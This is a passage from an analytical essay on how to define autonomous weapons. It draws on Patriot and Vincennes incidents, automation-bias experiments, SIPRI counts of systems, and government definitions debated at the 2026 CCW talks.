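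The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, six times as long as the operator in the timing example needs, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. The inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led to a new classification. They also couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could have held fire, but their training and the information they had gave them very little reason to.

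The inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributing factor. "Autonomous" here refers to the battery operating without a direct connection to its headquarters, not to the computer.

Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist with decades of experience of the Patriot, writes that after the Tornado incident commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. Units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so it could fire only once someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired, and the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F-18.

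The standby arrangement failed to provide effective control because, although nothing could fire until a person acted, that person didn't know what the action would do. An operator therefore needs enough time, a working button, and knowledge of which mode the machine is in.

The F-18 case is less clear, because someone might have been able to save the aircraft. An Army board concluded that there was enough evidence to end the engagement after the launch, and it recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews did what they were trained to do. If the board was right, the director had the power to intervene and didn't use it.

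In the official American review, the Defense Science Board (2005) blamed the very poor performance of the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, too little information sharing between air defence systems, and the Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol. That protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which the system engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. It recommended more operator involvement and control.

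The shootdowns are good evidence that trained people can supervise a weapon and still fail to stop its mistakes, but they don't show how often this happens. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the other nine successful and the ninth probably successful. The published inquiries don't give the number of false alarms that operators caught, and a caught false alarm is less likely to lead to an inquiry.

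### The USS Vincennes

In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment* that the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Their account is brief, and the word "identified" may oversimplify a confusing few minutes.

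If their account is right, the Vincennes crew's supervision of Aegis was more than nominal. They had the power to decide and used it, and the outcome would have been better if they had accepted the system's identification. The case is evidence against the assumption that human control makes attacks more accurate, but the command-relationship approach doesn't need that assumption, since people can be in control and still make a terrible decision. The case also doesn't show that Aegis should have decided by itself, because one correct identification is little evidence of how often it was right.

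### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice "automation bias" and the tendency to reject it too readily "algorithm aversion." An operator with automation bias could still refuse the machine's recommendations, unlike one who has too little time to intervene. But if she approves nearly all of them, her supervision has little effect.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser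 as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. That may be right, but changing an answer is sensible when the advice is correct, so these rates measure the machine's influence, not how often it misled people.

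Kahn and colleagues studied wrong advice separately, giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, wrong AI advice led cadets to change their answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the comparison group. (As a share of all rounds counted, including those with correct advice, the figures were 3.9% and 9.0%.) Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

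Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish this because cadets differ from other young people in many ways. For example, they were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice answers correct compared with 52% for the others. The gap in automation bias remained, however, after the researchers adjusted for this.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds counted roughly matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, and only about half of those should have had correct advice. To reach 45%, participants would have had to reject correct advice about nine times out of ten. Many of these "rejections" were probably rounds in which the AI confirmed an answer that was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep their answer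 out of confidence in themselves rather than distrust of the machine.

Another limitation matters more for supervised weapons. The experiment tested whether people follow bad advice, but not whether they fail to act when the machine gives no warning. Someone supervising a weapon often has to notice a mistake without any prompt.

People often deferred to a machine in an experiment where they couldn't check its advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 participants a series of eight pictures, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and visible for 0.65 seconds. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot gave its opinion, which participants didn't know was random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their answer 58%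 of the time. Their first answers were right 72% of the time, but accuracy after a disagreement fell to 54%, barely better than chance. Holbrook and colleagues didn't intend the task to model how militaries identify targets, but it shows how easily a confident adviser can replace a person's uncertain judgement.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky and two colleagues, reports the opposite tendency among soldiers in a more realistic setting. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the team tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of a real AI targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information closed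 this gap. Shereshevsky says that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This is probably the best evidence about soldiers and targeting software, but it compares trust in a machine with trust in an officer. Participants could trust the machine less and still approve too many mistakes from both.

Other studies suggest that the task matters a lot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked people whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without on-screen AI labels. The labels had no significant effect in simple scenes where people trusted their own eyes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five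 of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work.

So people seem to rely on a machine most when they can't check its advice or have little reason to try. An operator watching radar tracks has good reason to check the machine's advice but often can't. None of these experiments tested people in that position during a long, uneventful shift.

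### Interfaces, training and limits set in advance

Defenders of human supervision can reply that these are problems with particular weapons and crews, and that militaries can fix them.

One fix is a better interface. Hawley complains that the Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all-or-nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement. A message such as "launchers will fire as soon as they are ready" might have saved the F-18. In the timing example, a display that cut noticing to 1 second and judging to 3 would reduce the total to 6 seconds, just enough for a nearby operator under good conditions. Explanations may help people judge better, as the Israeli experiments suggest, but they also take time to read. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that software can narrow a commander's options before she knows there was a choice. A clearer display of the remaining options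 wouldn't show her what the software had left out.

Training is the other obvious fix, and the West Point results are encouraging. After 2003 the Army began teaching Patriot crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. An Army general described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic," and Hawley considers people very poor at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention.

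A more reliable machine could make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one weapon makes a mistake in every 20 attacks and its operator catches half of them, while a better weapon makes a mistake in every 200 and its operator catches none, having stopped checking because it is so rarely wrong. The better weapon still makes fewer uncorrected mistakes, one in 200 attacks instead of one in 40, but its operator supervises it in name only.

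The most promising reply is that people can exercise control before the weapon fires. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study by SIPRI and the ICRC (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), recommends combining three kinds of control. Users can limit the weapon, for example by restricting its types of target and where and how long it operates. They can control the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians away. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

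The first two kinds don't require fast reactions. The operator of the six-second gun might switch it on only during a missile attack, set it to ignore anything slower than a missile, use it only in airspace closed to other aircraft, and have it switch itself off after ten minutes. She still couldn't veto a particular shot, but her earlier decisions would significantly limit what the gun could hit. The Defense Science Board recommended a similar measure, safe return corridors for friendly aircraft.

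Limits like these can also be better than close supervision. Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against many ballistic missiles, because operators who checked each shot could be overwhelmed.

But the limits depend on how the machine performs. A rule to fire only at ballistic missiles wouldn't have saved the F-18, because the radar showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A time limit is useful only if the weapon stops when the time runs out, and an area limit only if the weapon can determine its location. Boulanin and colleagues say that users need "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects, and they can't have that without evidence about its reliability.

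The gun's operator controls the conditions under which it fires, but once an attack begins she is effectively out of the loop, so control before launch also doesn't make it an operator-supervised weapon. On this reply, humans can control a weapon they can't interrupt, but that control isn't supervision.

The supervised category can still be useful if "can intervene" means that a typical crew could stop a mistaken attack in the conditions where the military plans to use the weapon. A military could test this by inserting false alerts into exercises and counting how many the crew stopped. The result would apply only to that weapon, crew and workload, so a gun might count as supervised against one missile but not against ten. Its classification would depend on how fast it fires, how long its signals take and how often it makes mistakes.

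Whether a person can supervise a weapon depends partly on facts about the machine, such as how long it waits before it fires. The command-relationship approach was supposed to do without such facts, but relying on them doesn't make it the same as the technical approach. They matter to it because they affect whether people have a chance to correct the machine, and the machine's ability to run itself doesn't settle that. A crude gun that fires half a second after an alert is nearly impossible to supervise, while a sophisticated drone that circles for ten minutes before it attacks may be easy.

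Officials could still prefer the simpler check for a button and an operator, since it takes little effort and anyone can do it. But if they accepted the six-second gun's abort button as proof of supervision, the gun could qualify for DoD's exemption from senior review even though its operator always needs ten seconds to stop it.

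## Weapons that the two definitions sort differently

Real weapons test the two definitions better than the imaginary drone and the six-second gun, which can be given whatever features an argument needs. The same three questions apply to each weapon: does it govern its own behaviour, how well does it cope with uncertainty, and what can a human still do after activation?

### How the weapons work

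An anti-vehicle mine is the simplest case. A soldier buries and arms it, and it explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. A person on foot won't set off a mine that needs 150 kilograms of pressure, but the mine can't distinguish a tank from a school bus.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects warships against missiles. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it (Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). In automatic mode it searches for targets, tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its software tests whether an object is getting closer, whether the object's path leads to the ship, and whether its speed falls within limits that the crew can adjust.

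Suppose the crew sets a minimum speed of 200 metres per second. A missile flying towards the ship at 300 passes every test. An airliner crossing in front of the ship at 230 fails because it is not heading for the ship, and a helicopter coming in to land at 60 is too slow. But a damaged friendly jet heading straight for the ship at 220 would pass, and guns of this kind rarely have equipment for recognising friendly aircraft.

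A fire-and-forget missile follows the heat or radar reflection of the aircraft that its pilot picked, and nobody can redirect it after launch.

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target. People decide beforehand where it may search, for how long, and which category of target it may hit. When it detects an enemy air defence radar, it dives at the radar and explodes. Wednesday's crude drone, which dived at radio signals, was much like a Harpy.

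Ukraine's AI-guided attack drones can finish an attack by themselves once an operator has marked the target. CSIS reports that drones with target recognition can lock on from up to 2 kilometres away. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers 2 kilometres in 72 seconds and 300 metres in 11 seconds. The longer flight leaves enough time for a bus to pull up next to the target.

Some real drones need approval for each strike, as Monday's drone did, although public information makes it hard to judge how capable they are. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a report for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, describes two of them. The Australian Drone 40 is a quadcopter that a soldier can fire from a grenade launcher. It can reportedly recognise the radar profile of a T-72 tank, and its manufacturer's chief executive has said that it will never attack without human confirmation.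 The Blowfish, a Chinese uncrewed helicopter, has software for recognising vehicles, drones and people, and attacks once an operator approves.

Finally, some software recommends targets but can't fire weapons. It might compare satellite pictures with intercepted messages, rank the possible targets, and show the list to an officer.

| | Does it govern its own behaviour? | Does it cope with uncertainty? | What can a human do after activation? |
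|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Barely: it has one fixed response | Hardly at all | Dig it up, but not stop the explosion |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes, from search to firing | With fast objects approaching a ship, but little else | Watch, and stop it if there is time |
| Fire-and-forget missile | Yes, on the way to the target | With a target that moves | Nothing, but the pilot chose the target |
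| Harpy | Yes, in searching and attacking | With radars in unknown places, but not with whatever is next to them | Probably nothing (disputed) |
| Drone with a marked target | Yes, after lock-on | With jamming, wind and movement | Choose the target, then perhaps abort |
| Highly capable drone that needs approval | Yes, except for the decision to strike | With a lot | Approve or refuse each strike |
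| Software that recommends targets | Partly: it decides what to show | Depends on the software and its data | Accept, reject or ignore the advice |

The technical approach ranks the mine as the least autonomous and places the drone that needs human approval to attack near the top. The command-relationship approach roughly reverses this order, because nobody chooses which vehicle the mine destroys, while a person approves everything the drone attacks. The two approaches also rank the Harpy differently, but the gap is smaller because finding a hidden radar takes more ability than reacting to a vehicle's weight.

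### Disputed answers

People disagree about whether mines belong in this debate. TRENDS's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* calls landmines "fully automated" because they follow a fixed rule and never change their behaviour. Kayser groups them with other weapons that use sensors to detect a target and apply force to it. DoD's directive excludes mines by name. This exception is a sensible way to keep the policy manageable, but DoD would hardly need it if its definition clearly left mines out.

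Sari points out that selecting, in the ordinary sense, means preferring some candidates to others by some criterion. A mine that lets a cyclist pass and explodes under a lorry does this in a very thin sense, with weight as the criterion. One could argue that this is too thin to count as selecting, but then it is hard to say why the Phalanx's test of speed and direction counts, and the Phalanx might not select its targets either.

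Sari introduces the Phalanx as an example of "automated" weapons, then says in a footnote that it "autonomously" searches, tracks and engages. Both words are reasonable, because the gun performs a series of tasks without help, but it does so by applying a few fixed tests. Its last cell in the table is also uncertain, because whether the crew can stop a mistaken shot depends on how quickly they react.

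"Fire-and-forget" describes what happens after a missile is launched but doesn't specify who chose the target. An operator can have the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile follow a laser to a particular vehicle, or she can fire it at an area, where it searches by radar for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects cars, buses and buildings. DoD would count the second use as autonomous because she has chosen only a place and a type of target, even though the missile has the same radar and software in both cases.

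Sari thinks that even a weapon used this way does only part of the selecting, because militaries narrow down possible targets in stages and the weapon performs only the last ones. Suppose a region contains 400 military objects. Planners narrow these to the 60 that belong to its air defences, then to the 20 that are radars, and then to the 3 radars in one valley. People have now ruled out 397 of the 400 objects, but a Harpy attacks whichever of the remaining three it detects first, so the weapon still determines which radar crew is hit. Sari therefore wants definitions to focus on how operator and machine divide the work, a question that negotiators in Geneva have also argued over.

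The human role in the Harpy is the most openly disputed. In the doctoral thesis *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) reports that the manufacturer said in 2015 that there is "always a man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquire targets, and that current systems had no loitering mode. The company's publicity said that the Harpy "operates autonomously" and loiters for many hours. The publicity is more convincing because it describes how the weapon works and agrees with Boulanin and Verbruggen, who found that the original Harpy operates without any human involvement after launch. Perhaps the company meant that people choose the area and the type of target. By that standard, Tuesday's drone would also have had a human in the loop, even with its radio off.

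A manufacturer can have reasons to describe the same weapon in opposite ways. Kayser notes that some companies use "autonomy" to sound innovative, while others stress human decisions, perhaps because of the public debate. The newer Mini Harpy has a video link that lets an operator approve a strike and call it off up to the last moment, but its manufacturer also advertises "fully autonomous" operation as an option. Kayser thinks this most likely means that the weapon attacks without an operator's approval, though the advertising is unclear.

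For the Ukrainian drones, the answer depends on when activation happens. If it happens at launch, the operator still has much to do, including choosing the target. If it happens when she marks the target, she may have nothing left to do, because the link may fail at any moment. Either way, DoD would call the drone semi-autonomous as long as it attacks only the target she marked.

Sari says that software that only recommends targets is not a weapon, because it informs a decision to use force but doesn't apply any. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a UN research institute's collection of imaginary missions, adopts a Geneva draft under which a weapon must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target". Software that only recommends targets can't engage them. Classifying it separately seems right, but it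 can still be harmful, since an officer who approves whatever it recommends leaves most of the choice to the program. SIPRI (2025) also distinguishes such software from autonomous weapons, but recommends that rules for it build on what governments have learned about overseeing those weapons.

### Why neither definition implies the other

Let C stand for a weapon that can attack targets no human has individually chosen or approved. Let T stand for one that governs itself well and copes with a lot of uncertainty. The argument that the two are independent goes like this:

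1. The mine is C, because nobody chooses or approves the vehicle that sets it off.
2. The mine is not T, because it copes with almost nothing.
3. So a weapon can be C without being T.
4. The approval-bound drone is T, because it plans its route, handles bad weather and recognises vehicles.
5. The approval-bound drone is not C, because it can't strike until a person approves the target.
6. So a weapon can be T without being C.

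A weapon can also be autonomous under both definitions or neither. Tuesday's drone meets both, and a basic heat-seeking missile that a pilot fires at one particular aircraft meets neither. So someone can't infer what part people play in a weapon's attacks from how well it copes, or vice versa.

If someone rejects the first premise on the grounds that a mine doesn't really attack anything, the argument would still work with the drones from the Bakhmut test as the example. Those drones plainly carried out attacks but couldn't identify people who should be spared.

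The fifth premise is harder to defend if the drone needs approval only because of a setting, since the drone might then be C after all under a definition based on what a weapon "can" do. Engineers could remove this doubt by building the drone so that its trigger works only with a signal from the operator, which would make it unable to strike alone. But a supporter of the technical approach could reply that such a drone doesn't govern its own strikes, so it isn't fully T.

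This reply is fair for that one function, since asking whether a machine can strike without a person is nearly the same as asking whether it needs a person's approval to strike. But the drone's other abilities, such as navigating and recognising tanks, are the same with the new trigger as with the old one, so nobody could tell from them whether it needs approval.

The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, is a real example. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, it can reportedly detect a person 3 kilometres away in daylight, and its manufacturer, DODAAM, originally designed it to warn and shoot people by itself. Prospective customers worried about mistakes, so the company gave it three modes. In one, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to fire. In another, the gun fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. In the third, it fires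 by itself with nobody watching. DODAAM said that all its customers had chosen the password mode.

The turret uses the same cameras in every mode, and it cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian in any of them. Only the human's role changes, as it did for the drone between Monday and Tuesday.

The US government seems to accept this separation. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it explained that its definitions depend on whether people rely on the weapon to select and engage targets, which they can do even with a very simple machine. It said the definitions do not depend on "the sophistication of the machine reasoning", partly because technical criteria may become obsolete.

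### Do people step back only from capable machines?

A critic could accept all this and still think the distinction hardly matters. Commanders don't want weapons that hit the wrong things, so on this view they will hand over decisions only when machines become good at making them, and the two definitions will cover nearly the same weapons in practice.

There probably is such a tendency, but mines are an exception. Armies used mines long before they had computers, and a mine involves less human control over each attack than almost any modern drone.

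People also hand decisions to machines because humans are too slow, not because the machines understand their surroundings. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at tanks, are one example. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that a German one reacts in less than a millisecond, so no human could approve or supervise the shot. These systems judge incoming objects mainly by speed and trajectory. The US military, which pioneered the technology, had never fielded such a system by 2017, apparently in part because of the danger to civilians and friendly troops.

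Sometimes a more capable weapon gives people a larger role. The original Harpy had no mode in which an operator approved the attack. Its successor, the Harop, can also use cameras, which let an operator watch video and abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop with a human in the loop in April 2016, when it hit six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh.

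Some militaries have also refused to give up control. Germany, Britain and the United States all began developing loitering weapons that could attack by themselves, then cancelled them. Cost and technical problems contributed, but Boulanin and Verbruggen also cite the controversy over autonomous targeting and report that the US Air Force was reluctant to have a weapon it couldn't control at all times.

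The critic could reply that the mine is capable of its job, exploding under heavy vehicles, and that people give up control when a machine is good enough for the task they give it. That may well be true, but it changes the meaning of "capable" from coping with uncertainty to being good enough for the task. Whether a mine is good enough depends on whether the military using it is willing to hit school buses, even though the mine copes equally badly with uncertainty either way.

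### SIPRI's count

Boulanin and Verbruggen's dataset gives some idea of how many weapons can attack without human input. By April 2017 they had recorded 381 military systems with autonomous functions, of which 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear. They relied on public sources, including company websites, news reports, interviews and YouTube videos, and graded how reliable the information was. They found that 154 of the systems could do at least part of the work of targeting by themselves:

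| What the system does | Number |
|---|---|
| Helps an operator, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Can attack without direct human involvement | 49 |
| Helps an operator, but may also be able to attack by itself | 31 |
| Finds targets for others, almost always from an unarmed platform | 24 |

The 49 systems make up 28% of the armed systems. If all 31 unclear cases could also attack by themselves, the share would be 46%. Neither figure applies to weapons in general, because Boulanin and Verbruggen looked for systems with autonomous functions and concentrated on twelve large arms producers. They also counted types of system, so a gun installed on hundreds of ships counts the same as a prototype.

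Most of the 49 are defensive, like the Phalanx, and normally have a human supervisor. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four loitering weapons in service that could find and attack targets by themselves, all of them Israeli. They call loitering weapons the only offensive type known to have this ability, but they also describe Brimstone as able to search an area and attack what it finds. The inconsistency seems to arise because they left guided munitions such as Brimstone out of the dataset, as there were too many to map. Their count therefore misses some of the weapons that are hardest to classify.

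The number of countries also depends on which systems are included. Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air defence systems in at least 89 countries, about three times the 30 that Scharre and Horowitz counted as having supervised defensive weapons. Much of the gap may be because SIPRI's map also covers "semi-automatic" systems.

The figure of 49 is based on human involvement, and a count based on technical ability could be very different. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the targeting software in these weapons compares what its sensors detect with stored descriptions of targets, can't learn new ones after deployment, and is arguably closer to automation than to autonomy. If the definition required learning or an understanding of intent, the 2017 count might have been zero.

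The total is almost certainly higher now, because the dataset predates the AI-guided drones in Ukraine. Kayser's 2021 report covers only ten systems, too few to update the count, but it describes more producers in China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe, and weapons that can search larger areas for longer.

Even a current dataset wouldn't settle how common autonomous weapons are. The Congressional Research Service describes lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as using sensors and algorithms to identify and destroy a target "without manual human control". In March 2026, it wrote that LAWS were "not yet in widespread development". A month later, ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) listed the Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Harpy-like munitions among weapons that can select and engage targets without a person firing each shot, and noted that militaries have fielded such systems for decades.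 The Phalanx in automatic mode seems to fit the Congressional Research Service's description, so the agency presumably has something more advanced in mind.

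## What governments have written into their definitions

Governments disagree about whether anyone has lethal autonomous weapons yet, largely because they define them differently. Since 2012, the United States has defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* calls this the source of the most common definition. By the US definition, navies have had autonomous weapons for decades. Britain, France, China and Russia have all at some point used definitions that few or no weapons in service could meet.

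### Britain and "higher-level intent"

The British Ministry of Defence set the most demanding technical test. In a 2011 doctrine note, it expected an autonomous aircraft to be "capable of achieving the same level of situational understanding as a human". The ministry's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) dropped the comparison with a human but still required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". The system also had to perceive its surroundings and choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight, although people could still oversee it.

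The ministry said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. This was true by its own definition but gave little information about British weapons. The Royal Navy had the Phalanx, which can find and shoot down missiles by itself, and the Royal Air Force had Brimstone, which can search an area for armoured vehicles. Neither met the definition because neither can understand why its targets should be destroyed.

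In 2018, a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence called the UK Ministry of Defence's definition "clearly out of step with the definitions used by most other governments" and asked the ministry to bring it into line. The ministry replied that it had no plans to change the definition.

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the ministry's 2022 policy on military AI, softened the wording. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting limits on its operation beforehand. The policy changed Britain's test from what the machine understands to what people do. The new test covers many more weapons but is easier to satisfy, since a commander who limits a drone to one valley for two hours is involved in some way.

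Another Lords committee recommended in 2023 that Britain adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. The ministry had told the committee that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and hinder international talks. By August 2026 the British delegation in Geneva was saying almost the opposite of the 2017 doctrine. It told other states that the human exercises judgement and the system does not, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks. On that view, no machine could meet a standard that required it to understand intent, so the standard would be useless for deciding which weapons to regulate.

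### France, China and Russia

France's early definition was just as hard to meet, but mostly because of its test for human involvement. In a 2016 paper for the CCW, France described LAWS as fully autonomous systems with a "total absence of human supervision", which meant no communication or control link with the military chain of command. They would also be able to move, adapt to their surroundings, and aim and fire without human approval. France concluded that such weapons did not yet exist.

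Few militaries would want a weapon that meets this description. Even the drone that attacked any tank in a valley while its own radio was off might not qualify if it reported back after landing.

China proposed five characteristics in a 2018 position paper:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
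- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns by interacting with its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

People usually read the list as requiring a weapon to meet all five criteria, and almost no weapon does. The drones that Ukraine reportedly tested near Bakhmut are probably the closest real case. They could kill, they had no link to an operator, and their maker said they would attack everything they saw. But nobody has reported that they learned during use, so they would meet four of the criteria and still fall outside the definition. A state could also exclude a weapon from the definition by adding an abort button, even if no operator could press it in time.

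China's list of five criteria includes "indiscriminate effect". The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on weapons that meet all five would add little to existing law. In 2022 China clarified the list's purpose by dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have these characteristics, and acceptable ones, which people can suspend at any time. The criteria make more sense as a description of what China would ban than as a definition of autonomy.

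Russia told the CCW in 2019 that LAWS were uncrewed technical means "other than ordnance" intended to carry out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Ordnance includes missiles and other munitions, so the definition might exclude the Harpy, which is both an aircraft and a munition, for that reason alone. It also excludes any system whose operator is involved at all, even if the operator only chose the search area. A robot that delivers ammunition by itself could qualify because it carries out a support mission, while a missile that hunts for tanks could not.

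The Netherlands' 2017 definition covered weapons that select and engage targets matching predefined criteria, after a human decides to deploy them knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it begins. It does not require the weapon to learn or understand anything. A drone that selects and engages targets this way would meet the definition with its radio off, but not with its radio on if an operator could use it to stop the attack.

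| Definition | Main test | What it probably leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2012, revised 2023) | Can select and engage targets without further human intervention | Weapons that attack only what an operator selected |
| France (2016) | No supervision and no link to the chain of command | Anything that stays in contact with its commanders |
| United Kingdom (2017) | Understands higher-level intent | Every weapon then in service |
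| Netherlands (2017) | Selects targets by set criteria in an attack nobody can stop | Weapons with a working abort function |
| China (2018) | Five criteria, including learning and no possibility of termination | Weapons that people can stop, or that don't learn |
| Russia (2019) | Uncrewed, not ordnance, and no operator involvement | Missiles, and weapons whose operators play any part |

### Why set the threshold so high?

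Critics suspect that states choose high thresholds to protect their own weapons. A government can support a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" and give up nothing if its definition covers only machines that don't exist. The suspicion seems reasonable, especially for China's list, but states also have good-faith reasons for choosing high thresholds.

The CCW group's mandate concerns *emerging* technologies. China argued in Geneva in August 2026 that this excludes weapons that have existed for a long time and that other rules already cover. It also worried that a wide scope would hold back future technology. Czechia didn't want the definition to include air defences and the systems that protect vehicles against rockets, since these have to react within strict time limits and can protect civilians. Ukraine said an agreement will work only if states are willing to accept it.

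These are decent reasons for not *banning* the Phalanx, but weaker reasons for saying it isn't autonomous, because a treaty can define a broad category and prohibit only part of it. Many states now want roughly this. Brazil spoke for a group of about 40 states that supports a "two-tiered approach", which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the design and use of others.

The two-tier idea may explain why France changed its position. Every state has a reason to keep its own arsenal out of a definition that amounts to a list of banned weapons, but much less reason to oppose a broad definition that only determines which weapons the rules address. France told the group that the characterisation did not determine which measures would apply, and that it should therefore be broad, technologically neutral and able to evolve. The French paper of 2016 had taken a very different position.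 Norway likewise saw no problem in including close-in guns like the Phalanx, because they raise no particular concerns about human control and the rules could reflect that.

### "Identify", "user" and "operator"

The text that states eventually agreed on began as a "rolling text", a draft that the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising after 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists five drafts or sets of suggestions covering its opening part between November 2024 and September 2025. Diplomats called the result a "characterisation" because some states did not want to commit to a definition.

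In November 2024, the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed on a definition covering a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without intervention by a human "user" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). By December 2025, the group's draft required that a system be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human "operator". Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair explained the changes at a January 2026 meeting, including the switch from "user" to "operator" and the return of "identify".

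The change from "and/or" to a plain list matters more than it may seem:

- **2024:** (identify *or* select) *and* engage
- **2025:** identify *and* select *and* engage

Suppose a drone recognises three tanks and marks them on a screen. Its operator picks one, and the drone flies there and attacks it without further help. This drone meets the 2024 version but not the 2025 one, because it identified and engaged the target but a person selected it. The 2025 version also excludes a drone that gets a list of five tanks an analyst has already identified and decides which of them to hit, although many people would worry more about that drone.

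Norway called its acceptance of this change a big concession. It accepted the stricter list because, under the draft, a weapon still falls within the characterisation when a person has only set its target parameters.

Replacing "user" with "operator" narrows the group of people whose intervention counts. A user could be the commander who orders a strike, but "operator" more naturally means the person at the controls. On Thursday, a colonel had to approve the drone's strikes near villages. If the colonel gave the final approval and the operator did nothing, a literal reader could say that no operator had intervened. Later drafts referred to a human "operating the system", which describes an activity instead of a job title, but it is still a bit unclear whether the colonel counts.

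The December draft also specified intervention "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging targets. That phrase made it clear that an operator who merely keeps a drone in the air isn't intervening in the relevant sense. States dropped the phrase from the final version, though they presumably still mean the same thing.

### The last week of negotiations

When the group met for its final session on 31 August 2026, the characterisation was in paragraph 25 of a draft report. The ICRC (2026) had urged states that month not to weaken it or narrow its scope, because every later provision depends on it. Most delegations said they could accept the paragraph but asked for changes.

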